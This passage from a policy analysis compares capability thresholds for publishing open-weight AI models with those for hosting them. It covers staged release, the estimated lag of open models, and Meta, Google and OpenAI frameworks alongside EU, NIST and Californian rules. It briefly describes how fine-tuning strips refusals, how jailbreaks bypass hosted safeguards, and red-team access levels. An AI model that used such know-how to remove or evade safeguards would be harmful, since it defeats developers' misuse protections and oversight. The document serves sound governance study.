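Özcan and colleagues leave setting the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Agreement may be hard to reach, as their comparison of two reports on AI and biological weapons shows. The US National Academies and RAND both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without human expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised biological design tools and sounded less urgent, while RAND examined general-purpose models and warned that they were rapidly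 approaching expert level. Institutes that relied on different reports might draw their tiers in different places.

The restricted tier is also hard to secure, because each approved researcher holds a complete copy of the weights and one leak makes the model public. If 100 researchers had copies and each had a 1 percent chance of leaking theirs in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63 percent. Access through a sandbox avoids this, so it is safer for models that would do serious harm if they became public.

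### Stages that depend on evidence

Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open-weight models, also wants developers to widen access gradually. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes a release that starts with API access for a limited group, widens to monitored public access, and may end with publication of the weights. At each step, the developer chooses "the most open option the evidence supports".

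Defenders who get the model early can repair weaknesses before attackers have it. If vetted defenders can also fine-tune it, they can build tools to detect attacks. Selected safety researchers can study the weights to learn how easily the safeguards can be removed. Under monitored public access, the developer can then see how people try to misuse the model and can still close their accounts.

One possible stage is fine-tuning through an API, which Thinking Machines says gives users most of the benefits of openness while the provider keeps control. The company runs such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Many customers who want open weights so they can adapt a model could use a service like this, although it wouldn't help an organisation that must keep its data on its own premises.

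A developer learns more from releasing a model in stages than from a single test before release, but the information is incomplete. People who plan serious crimes have reason to avoid a monitored service or to hide what they are doing on it, so a year with little detected misuse through an API is weak evidence of what they would do with a private copy. Staged release is more useful for preparing defenders than for predicting misuse.

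Thinking Machines calls its proposal a high-level framework. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should stop a release, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish more detailed criteria.

### Months of delay

Under a simpler rule, a developer would publish each model's weights a fixed number of months after it begins to host the model. Outsiders could check compliance by comparing the two dates. Defenders would know how long they had to prepare, and customers could plan around the next release.

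A delay does not make a model less capable, however. It reduces harm only if defenders use the time, or if comparable models appear in the meantime so that the release adds less risk. A fixed delay can also become too short as hosted safeguards improve.

Suppose a developer adopts a 13-month delay when its newest hosted model is at the hosted threshold. The model it publishes then, from 13 months earlier, is acceptable under the example's assumptions. Over the next year, better safeguards let the developer host models 12 months more capable. It still waits 13 months, so it now publishes a model only 1 month behind the one that was at the hosted threshold a year before. Once released, that model would do about 8 times as much harm as the developer accepts. The delay would still be long enough only if society had become about 8 times better at preventing the harm.

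A schedule with a safety test avoids this problem. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed one in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 memo from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York. Leading American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies. Under the proposal, they would get it in return for releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

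The three worry more that American developers will publish too little than too much. According to the memo, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. American companies release open models irregularly, so other businesses can't plan around them, and the leading developers don't publish even their older models. Regular releases would let many hosting companies compete to offer American models, pushing prices down towards the cost of computing.

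The independent evaluation is the only safeguard in this proposal, because the schedule just determines when a model is due for testing. If an evaluator fails a model, the developer either misses its date or publishes a weaker model. A company promised legal protection in return for regular releases would have a strong reason to press for an easy test.

The memo also requires the models to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, and Gupta, Fuller and Speer concede that the range between "good enough" and "too dangerous" is narrow. It may not exist. In the running example, a model at the open threshold is 13 months behind a hosted model at the hosted threshold. If the best Chinese open model is only 4 months behind that hosted model, an American model that beat it would be far above the open threshold.

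The range reappears if the evaluator counts only the harm that a release adds. The Chinese model in this example already does 5 times as much harm as the American developer would accept from its own release. The developer could add the amount it accepts on top of that, which allows a model about 1 month ahead of the Chinese one. That would be enough to compete, but only because the Chinese model had already exceeded the limit.

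### No further than the best open model

A developer can also set its open threshold by comparison, and publish only models that are no more dangerous than the best one people can already download. Thinking Machines used a version of this test for its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, asking whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking tasks and were comparable to existing open models, so the company decided to publish the weights. It says staying behind the most dangerous open model is "important but not sufficient", because a new model might be easier to use or adapt.

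The comparison is most likely to mislead on ease of use, because people can't run every model they can download. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that a compressed version of Inkling-Small fits on a single high-end AI chip, far less hardware than Kimi K3 needs. Thinking Machines nevertheless concluded that its models did not meaningfully broaden access, because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas.

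If every developer strictly followed the relative rule, the best open model would never get better. In practice, the open threshold would rise each time a company that ignored the rule released a stronger model.

Some defenders of open models object to any rule that keeps open models behind closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises laws that exempt cheap or small models but create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, beyond which developers of open models face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply. This is a good reason to set a threshold that developers can test against before release. The objection applies more to vague rules such as "acceptable risk" than to a lower threshold, and comparison with a named public model is a fairly clear test.

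### How far behind open models are

A relative rule makes the gap equal to the current lag of open models. In May 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that the most capable open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many measures of ability. That is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 3 months and about 7 points, so a gap in points doesn't convert into months at a constant rate.

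The UK AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and estimated that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka, gives more recent figures. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

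The lag therefore shrinks when someone publishes a strong open model and grows until the next one. It hasn't fallen steadily, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Public test scores may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. The private results may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may offer slightly worse versions.

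The lag also depends on the hardware people have. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. But Tom's Hardware points out that this compares models running on large hosted systems. On the index Mozilla used for its hardware comparison, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip was 23.

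### Comparing the lag with the gap

The required gap and the measured lag are both in months, so they can be compared directly. The table assumes that the best hosted model is exactly at its developer's hosted threshold, that harm doubles every 4 months, and that the published model has no durable safeguards and no extra exposure. The table gives the harm from the published model as a multiple of the harm the developer accepts.

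| Published model's distance behind the hosted one | 5% of harm gets past hosted safeguards | 10% gets past | 40% gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14 times the limit | 7 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 10 times | 5 times | 1.3 times |
| 7 months | 6 times | 3 times | 0.7 times |
| 12 months | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 0.3 times |
| **Distance required** | **17 months** | **13 months** | **5 months** |

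The earlier examples used 5 percent for biology and 40 percent for cyberattacks. With those figures, a lag of 4 to 7 months is close to the gap required for cyberattacks, so letting developers match the best open model would be a reasonable rule there. For biology, the same rule would allow models that do 6 to 10 times as much harm as the developer accepts. The biology estimate is rougher because open models' lag may be longer or shorter there than for cyberattacks.

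The hosted model may also be well below its threshold. If it could become 6 months more capable before its developer had to stop hosting it, an open model would need to be only 7 months behind it instead of 13. A rule that ties open models only to the closed frontier doesn't account for this margin. It would hold back harmless models while the frontier was still safe, and might allow the release of dangerous ones after the frontier had moved far beyond the point where safeguards became necessary.

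The multiples describe the total harm from a model, not the harm its release adds to that from models already public, so they are more useful to a government considering a rule for all developers than to one developer acting alone.

### Why the size of the gap is still unknown

Tse and colleagues write that thresholds specific to open-weight models do not yet exist. Their framework doesn't supply numbers, Özcan and colleagues leave that work to safety institutes, and Thinking Machines has not yet published its criteria. To calculate the gap between the two thresholds from measured safeguards, someone would need to know how much harm the safeguards prevent, which testers don't currently measure.

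The UK AI Security Institute, for example, measured how long an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards. To convert that time into a share of harm, we would need to know how long real attackers would keep trying. With the same laboratory result, the gap would be about 4 months if half of them gave up before they succeeded, and about 17 months if 95 percent did.

The rate at which harm grows is even harder to measure. Benchmarks show how quickly models improve at test questions, but serious biological attacks are too rare to show how quickly the danger rises with those scores. Suppose hosted safeguards let through 5 to 40 percent of the harm, and harm doubles every 3 to 6 months. The required gap could then be anywhere from 4 to 26 months, so a developer that announced a single figure would be hiding most of its uncertainty.

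Any figure would also go out of date quickly. Someone may discover a new jailbreak, or a company may add a classifier that blocks most attacks. A gap calculated for the older model in the institute's comparison would have been much too small for the newer model, released six months later.

A developer can set an open threshold even without knowing the gap. It can estimate how much harm the modified model would do after public release and compare that with its limit, then judge separately whether its safeguards are good enough to host a more capable model. Errors in measuring those safeguards would then affect only the hosting decision, which the developer can reverse. The open threshold would still depend on uncertain estimates of harm, but it wouldn't change each time someone found or fixed a jailbreak.

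## What developers' safety frameworks say about open release

Meta, Google and OpenAI all host their strongest models and have published the weights of others. None of them sets a lower capability threshold for publishing a model than for hosting it. Each company's framework can still allow the company to host a model but not to publish its weights, because the tests, the safeguards or the duty to protect the weights may depend on how the model is released.

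Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, has the most detailed rules on open release. Among Meta, Google and OpenAI, only Google makes an explicit exception for open weights, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI still relies on its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, it added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, but it described the older document as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

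| Question | Meta | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a separate capability level for open release? | No | No | No |
| Is there a separate test? | Yes, after further training in dangerous skills | None stated | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| Are there separate safeguards? | No fixed list, but safeguards must withstand attackers who can retrain the model | No, but the scale of a release affects the assessment | No, but publishing weights can call for a new review |
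| Does open release excuse a developer from protecting the weights? | No exception stated | Yes, if the benefits outweigh the risks | No exception stated |

Concordia AI and Z.AI, by contrast, call for a separate margin for open weights in their framework, though they give no number.

### How Meta's tests depend on the form of release

Meta promises in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) to apply the same standards to all its frontier models, "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed". The limit on risk is the same, but Meta assumes a more capable attacker when it plans to publish the weights, so a model that is within the limit as a hosted service may exceed it as a download.

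Meta's framework covers five forms of deployment. Meta can keep a model for its own staff, give it to vetted outsiders, try it on a small percentage of users, release it widely in its products, or publish the weights. Before a small trial, Meta may do only a preliminary assessment. The risk is limited because the company can end the trial. Similarly, Google may skip its full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Neither company could safely skip a full assessment before publishing weights.

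In its cybersecurity tests, Meta adds tools and supporting software to a model meant for an app or an API. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it also fine-tunes the model for the tests. It does the same for a hosted model that customers will be able to fine-tune, since they could teach it new skills too.

The pass mark is the same in every case. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences, and counts how often the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the result is below 75 percent in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model's risk as moderate or lower. Allowing ten attempts makes the test fairly sensitive. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a challenge only 13 percent of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts with a probability of

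1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

If a model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta must give it harder tests, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off standard alarms. Until it has those results, Meta provisionally rates the model High for the planned form of release and does not release it in that form.

Suppose a model's best result is 68 percent with tools and 79 percent after fine-tuning. Meta may offer it through an API without running the harder tests, but must run them before publishing the weights. If fine-tuning always added 11 points, Meta's single pass mark would be equivalent to 75 percent for hosting and 64 percent for open release, both measured before fine-tuning.

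Meta may also consider what an attack would cost and whether attackers have enough computing power. A very large open model could therefore get a lower risk rating than a small one with the same scores. This is reasonable as long as nobody offers the large model cheaply through an outside service.

When Meta tests a closed model's safeguards, it assumes that people will use the best available jailbreaks through an API. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training.

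Meta gives an example from biology of what safeguards must achieve on a model above the moderate level. On BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support biological weapons, the model must refuse or respond safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under each of a typical set of attacks.

Refusal training alone would probably not get an open model past this standard if the attacks included fine-tuning. In FAR.AI's tests, which used different questions, some of Meta's Llama 3 models refused as few as 5 percent of the questions once their safeguards were removed. Meta does not specify whether the attacks in its example include fine-tuning. If they are only jailbreaks, an open model could pass with refusals that anyone can remove, which would go against Meta's general rule for testing open weights.

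The example is lenient even for a hosted model. An attacker who gets 60 percent of harmful requests answered can often succeed by rewording the rest. A host can partly offset this by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts.

### What Meta may do at each risk level

Meta first rates a model without counting any safeguards, then assesses the risk that remains with them in place. A model is rated High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes Meta lists, meaning the model would be a material factor. The table shows what the rating means for the two main forms of release.

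| Rating before safeguards | Hosted release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Meta may deploy the model without special safeguards against catastrophe | Meta may publish the weights if the fine-tuned model also gets this rating |
| High | Meta may deploy the model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Meta may publish the weights only if the risk stays that low when attackers retrain the model |
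| Critical | The condition for High applies, and Meta must also keep the risk acceptable during development | The same conditions apply, but Meta may have no safeguard that could meet them |

The condition is much harder to meet for open release, for example when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. Meta says it will retest such a model with whatever protections are available for the planned release. Its examples are classifiers, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging, all of which anyone running a private copy can leave out. Meta also says it will consider giving defenders, such as major software providers, special access to the model. It does not rule out publishing the weights, but it names no safeguard that would make this acceptable.

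A model can reach Critical because continuing to develop it would be dangerous, or because deploying it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, with the model as the essential controlling factor, and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the proposed form of release. The same model can therefore get two ratings. If classifiers and identity checks would control the risk on Meta's servers but nothing would control it after a download, the model is High as a hosted service, which Meta may deploy, and Critical as a proposed open release, which Meta may not publish.

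Read literally, the rule means that a plan to publish a model could make it Critical and hold up work on it, even though Meta could host it safely. Meta says that ordinary development of Critical models cannot continue because their weights need such tight control. Meta would presumably drop the plan, and the model would be High again.

Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a deployment. Meta says that if it first hosts a model and later publishes it, it will update its public safety report, because people will be able to do more with the model.

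### What Meta changed in 2026

The first version of Meta's framework dates from February 2025. According to the change log, that version's measure was "Do not release" for a High model and "Stop" for a Critical model. Meta has since changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with mitigations". It also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard for deciding whether a model is High or Critical.

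The new standard is stricter. A model can be a material factor in a catastrophe without being the essential one, so weaker models can reach High. However, Meta may now deploy a High model once its safeguards are good enough, which makes the new measures more permissive.

For hosted models, the more permissive part of the revision probably matters more, since a company with good classifiers and monitoring can realistically meet the condition. For open weights, few safeguards still work after release, so High still means roughly "Do not release", and more models can now reach it. On paper, Meta has therefore lowered its threshold for open release and given itself more room to host dangerous models. Meta does not describe the revision this way, and a lot depends on how its staff judge what is a material factor.

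Meta also added loss of control as a risk area, covering situations in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta expects such failures to be about as likely in any form of deployment, including use by its own staff. By contrast, it expects biological and cyber catastrophes to come mainly from attackers using released models. The form of release may therefore affect the chance of losing control less than the chance of misuse. It could still affect the response, because no one can shut down every copy of a published model.

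Meta's revised definition of a frontier model may leave a gap in what its framework covers. The framework covers models that Meta trained with at least 10^26 calculations. It also covers models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as capable as one Meta has already found dangerous.

Suppose Meta has rated a hosted model moderate risk without fine-tuning it, because users could not fine-tune it. Meta then trains a slightly weaker model for open release, using less than 10^26 calculations. This model could fall outside the framework's definition, so Meta might not have to fine-tune it before publishing the weights, even though an attacker could fine-tune it past the hosted model's level. Meta could close this gap by applying the framework to every capable model it plans to publish.

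### Protecting the weights and publishing them

All three companies promise stronger protection against theft of a model's weights once the model becomes dangerous enough. Google explains that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use the dangerous abilities. The same is true of people who download the weights from a public website.

A developer that takes the danger of theft seriously therefore has to take publication at least as seriously. Suppose that a public leak of a model's weights would cause 100 units of expected harm, and that better security would reduce the chance of a leak from 20 percent to 5 percent. The security would prevent 15 units of expected harm, while publishing the weights would cause the full 100.

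When a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires both security controls and safeguards against misuse. When a model reaches High in self-improvement, meaning that it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, the only specific requirement is security controls, which include strictly limiting access to the model. Publishing the weights would defeat these controls, but OpenAI does not say that it would keep the weights of such a model unpublished.

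If a company protects a model's weights because of what outsiders could do with them, that reason is just as strong on the day of release. The company could reply that its duty to protect the weights ends when it releases them. OpenAI leaves room for this view by asking for security controls on High models "as they are developed". Security before release also helps prevent tampering that could put hidden faults into every copy, so even a developer committed to open weights needs to guard its servers.

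A developer could also protect the original model and release a copy from which it had durably removed the dangerous abilities. Meta's rules for a High model are consistent on this reading, because the weights that need protection are not the ones people can download. This approach works only if attackers cannot cheaply restore those abilities.

Unlike theft, publication also helps researchers, businesses and defenders. A company may therefore have good reason to prevent theft of a model that it would be willing to publish, but it has to show that the benefits of publishing are worth the harm. Google makes this argument in its framework.

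### Google's exception for open weights

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches this level when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. In 2026, Google added a lower Tracked Capability Level for models that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

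A model that reaches either level has to meet two conditions before Google deploys it externally. Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level. It must also protect the weights to a recommended standard, or have another reason to accept the security in place. One reason Google allows is that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

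This exception excuses Google only from the security condition. The company must still find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, which is difficult without control of the model. Google's examples of safeguards are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, the detection and patching of jailbreaks, user checks, and rewards for people who report flaws. Of these, only the safety training comes with downloaded weights, and users can undo it.

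The exception is also vague. Google doesn't explain which benefits count, how it will weigh them against the risks, or whether it will disclose using the exception. The exception applies even to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. For such a model, Google recommends the strongest security in its framework and warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic if people have no effective defence against the systems others build with it. Benefits large enough to outweigh that danger are hard to imagine, but Google has not ruled out publishing such a model.

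Google's explanations of its security levels are a better guide to open release than the exception is. The levels follow a RAND scale. For models that help with biological and similar weapons, Google recommends level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google considers this enough because the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. If Google published the weights, those people could download them.

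For cyberattacks, Google recommends the same level for a different reason. It thinks automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage from stolen weights, so stronger security is probably not worth slowing innovation. The same defences might also limit the damage from published weights. Two models can therefore need the same security but differ greatly in how dangerous they would be to publish, so a developer should not use the recommended security level alone to decide which weights to release.

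The Tracked Capability Level for weapons could in practice work as a lower threshold for open release. Google has to review the remaining risk from a model that reaches this level, but recommends no particular security level for it. A hosted model might pass the review with ordinary monitoring and filters, while an open model, which has fewer safeguards, could fail well before it reached the Critical level. However, Google does not present the new level as a limit on open weights, and the outcome would depend on how much risk its reviewers accept.

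Google is less specific than Meta about testing. Its staff add software, computing power and "other augmentations" to estimate what people could build with a model. The augmentations could include fine-tuning, but Google does not require fine-tuning when it assesses a model whose weights it plans to publish. An assessment without fine-tuning could underestimate the danger of an open release, and weighing the benefits of release would not correct that error.

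### Safeguards OpenAI could still count on

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For each plausible way of misusing the model to cause severe harm, the company must show that users will not be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

Monitoring and vetting end once the weights are published, so OpenAI would have to show that the model itself resists misuse. Its examples of suitable methods are refusal training, unlearning, filtering of training data, training against jailbreaks, and changes to the model's internal processing while it runs. Someone with the weights can undo the refusals and run the model without the changes to its processing.

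Filtering might eventually be enough for biology, but cybersecurity has no comparable option. Therefore, for now, OpenAI's rule has almost the same effect as a ban on publishing models rated High in either area. Unlike a ban, the rule would allow publication without any change to the framework if someone developed a sufficiently durable safeguard.

OpenAI includes the release of weights among its examples of safeguards. It appears in a list of access conditions that can differ between users, along with rate limits and permission to fine-tune, so it fits a gated download for trusted organisations much better than publication for everyone.

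OpenAI's newer protections rely even more on control of its servers. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. It said that controls on the system around a model become more important as more people get access. Constantin reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power. Someone running a downloaded model can avoid that extra computation by leaving the monitoring out.

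OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its wider changes include stronger monitoring during development, earlier safeguards and stricter protections when it expands a model's later training. These changes mainly address dangers inside OpenAI. A revised framework could also settle whether the duty to protect the weights of a model rated High rules out publishing them.

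### How a rival's release changes the rules

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

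If a rival published a High model whose refusals anyone could remove, OpenAI could not justify publishing a similar model with ordinary refusals, because they would give no more protection than the rival's. A filter that made misuse considerably more expensive might be enough. The condition therefore slows the increase in risk from one release to the next but doesn't prevent it, since a company can easily be a little more careful than a reckless competitor.

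Google sets fewer conditions on taking rivals' releases into account. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low. It weighs this alongside the effectiveness of its safeguards and the history of misuse when judging the remaining risk. Google does not promise to announce that a rival's release influenced its decision, or to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. For an open release, it could cite the rival's model to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, then cite the benefits of openness to excuse the lack of security.

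In both OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, the capability thresholds for misuse stay the same when a rival releases a model. OpenAI's baseline for biology is fixed at 2021, and Google's is fixed as a world without generative AI. A dangerous model therefore keeps its rating when an equally dangerous one appears, but its developer may then be able to release it with weaker protection.

Meta also defines catastrophic outcomes by comparison with what people could do without general-purpose AI. It tests similar models from other companies and includes the results in its safety reports, but it has no rule that relaxes the required safeguards after a rival's release. Meta must still reduce a High model's risk to moderate or lower. Mark Zuckerberg argues for wide access to AI more strongly than the heads of many other leading developers, but Meta's framework gives it less room than OpenAI's or Google's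 to use a competitor's release as a reason to publish a dangerous model.

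## What laws and official guidance require of each form of release

Neither the European Union nor the United States has set a lower capability threshold for publishing a model than for hosting it. But under their rules, publishing the weights can change which duties apply, how the developer must test the model and which safeguards count. The EU's rules make a dangerous model harder to publish than to host. The US government's voluntary testing framework does not cover open models.

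### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe to document each model for regulators and for businesses that build products on it, as the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) explains. Article 53(2) of the Act exempts open-source models from this requirement. For a model to qualify, its developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A downloadable model with a restrictive licence may therefore not qualify.

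The exemption only reduces paperwork, and it does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that a frontier release does not qualify for the exemption. If Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is in the systemic-risk category, publishing its weights would not excuse Meta from any of these duties.

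The Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, whether it plans to host the model or publish it. Below that figure, developers of open models have lighter duties than developers of hosted models, but above it their duties are the same.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, however. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models say they wrote them for about 5 to 15 companies. But they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 training operations within a few years. The developer of an open model far behind the frontier could then have the same duties as the developer of the best hosted one. The experts suggest raising the figure, giving companies a quick way to contest it, or considering a model's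 capabilities as well as its computing power.

### How the Code of Practice treats a plan to publish

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives companies one way to meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies may comply in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. Those powers include recalling models, but a recall is effective only while a model is hosted.

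A company that signs the Code defines its own risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities. It may release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Nothing in the chapter requires a lower tier for open weights, but several provisions make the form of release matter:

- The company has to consider its release strategy as a possible source of risk, along with how easily attackers could remove the model's safeguards.
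- Safeguards have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".
- Testers have to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and fine-tuning is one of the methods the chapter lists.
- The company has to leave a safety margin for improvements after the test and for safeguards that people bypass or switch off.

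If a model's risk is acceptable only because of its refusals and classifiers, a company that signs the Code may host the model but can't honestly call the risk of publishing it acceptable. The Code's wording here doesn't favor either form of release, but its effect is stricter on open release. It comes close to the rule that a developer should stop publishing models at the point where its hosted models first need safeguards.

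How strict this is depends on the company, because the chapter sets no figure for acceptable risk and requires only an "appropriate" margin. But the company must justify its decision, including the margin, in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. An official could therefore ask why the same margin was enough for a release that nobody can reverse.

The Code also has a shortcut for models that are as safe as an earlier one, and a company that uses it doesn't need outside evaluators. Suppose a company has assessed a hosted model and now wants to openly release a new model with the same test scores. To use the shortcut, it also has to show that no known difference in safeguards would materially increase the risk. If the hosted model was safe only because of its classifiers, the new one fails this condition and needs a full assessment. The new model could qualify if the earlier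 one was itself an open release that passed a full assessment. A company's first open release at a given capability would therefore get more scrutiny than later ones.

### When the duty to protect the weights ends

Companies that sign the Code also have to protect their weights from theft. They must plan for attackers that include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The duty ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that people can already download.

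This exemption covers only models that are less capable than the best open model. If the best open model scores 60 on some agreed measure, the Code requires a company with a model at 60 to guard its weights, but not a company with a model at 58. If someone then releases an open model that scores 65, both companies are exempt.

This rule measures marginal risk against a baseline that changes as new models are released, so one careless release ends the duty for every weaker model. It is also unclear which capabilities count, since a model could be worse than an open rival at most tasks but better at virology, which matters most for this risk. The chapter tells companies to interpret its terms in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours comparing the models one danger at a time.

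The exemption covers only security, so the company must still find the risk of misuse acceptable before release. Unlike Google's framework, the Code ends the security duty at publication without requiring the company to weigh the benefits against the risks.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might apply these rules. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, based it mainly on the Code, and included the security exemption. One risk tier covers models that make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. The developer may not publish the weights of such a model, but may host it if the developer checks the identity of users who want its advanced abilities, monitors use, filters requests and answers, and verifies that thousands of hours of attacks reveal no universal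 jailbreak.

The example therefore sets a capability level at which publishing stops but hosting can continue, which the Code itself does not do. The level is also fairly low. The developer presumes a model has reached it if the model does about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all from 2025. METR says the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and the example doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

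For hacking, the example doesn't explicitly ban open weights. But once a model can solve half of the challenges that take a typical expert eight hours, the developer has to check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for cybercrime before deploying the model outside the company. The developer could do neither for a public download, so these requirements have much the same effect as a ban.

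The biology tier is fixed, but the security exemption can change. If a rival published a more capable model, the developer could therefore stop guarding weights that it had still promised not to publish. That would do little harm if the rival's model were better at every dangerous task, but the developer would need to check this first.

### NIST's draft guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of the voluntary guidelines NIST AI 800-1, counts publishing weights as one of several "distribution channels", alongside an API. The same seven objectives apply to every channel, from identifying risks to disclosing how the developer manages them.

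The most useful recommendation for setting thresholds concerns red teams, the testers who play the part of attackers. A developer should consider each level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the weights themselves, and find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. The result can separate models that are safe to host from models that are safe to publish:

| Lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds | What the result suggests |
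|---|---|
| API | Do not release the model until the safeguards improve |
| Weights | Host the model but do not publish it |
| None | Host or publish the model, with a margin for what later attackers may learn |

This table follows from the guidelines' advice to base the form of release on the remaining risk, though the guidelines do not include it. A developer that applies the same test and standard of success to both forms of release still stops publishing models before it stops hosting them.

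The institute also recommends a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain, partly because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. This affects published models most, because developers have what the institute calls "severely limited" options to roll them back. It suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects.

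Two other parts of the draft favour open release. Under the draft, developers should judge only a model's marginal risk, and they need to guard the weights only when its safety depends on keeping them secret. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the institute revised the draft to stress marginal risk and to support "proportional application" by developers of open models. The guidelines are in effect stricter on open release, but a company can ignore them without penalty.

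### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Publishing weights clearly counts as deployment, since anyone who downloads them can modify and copy the model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count.

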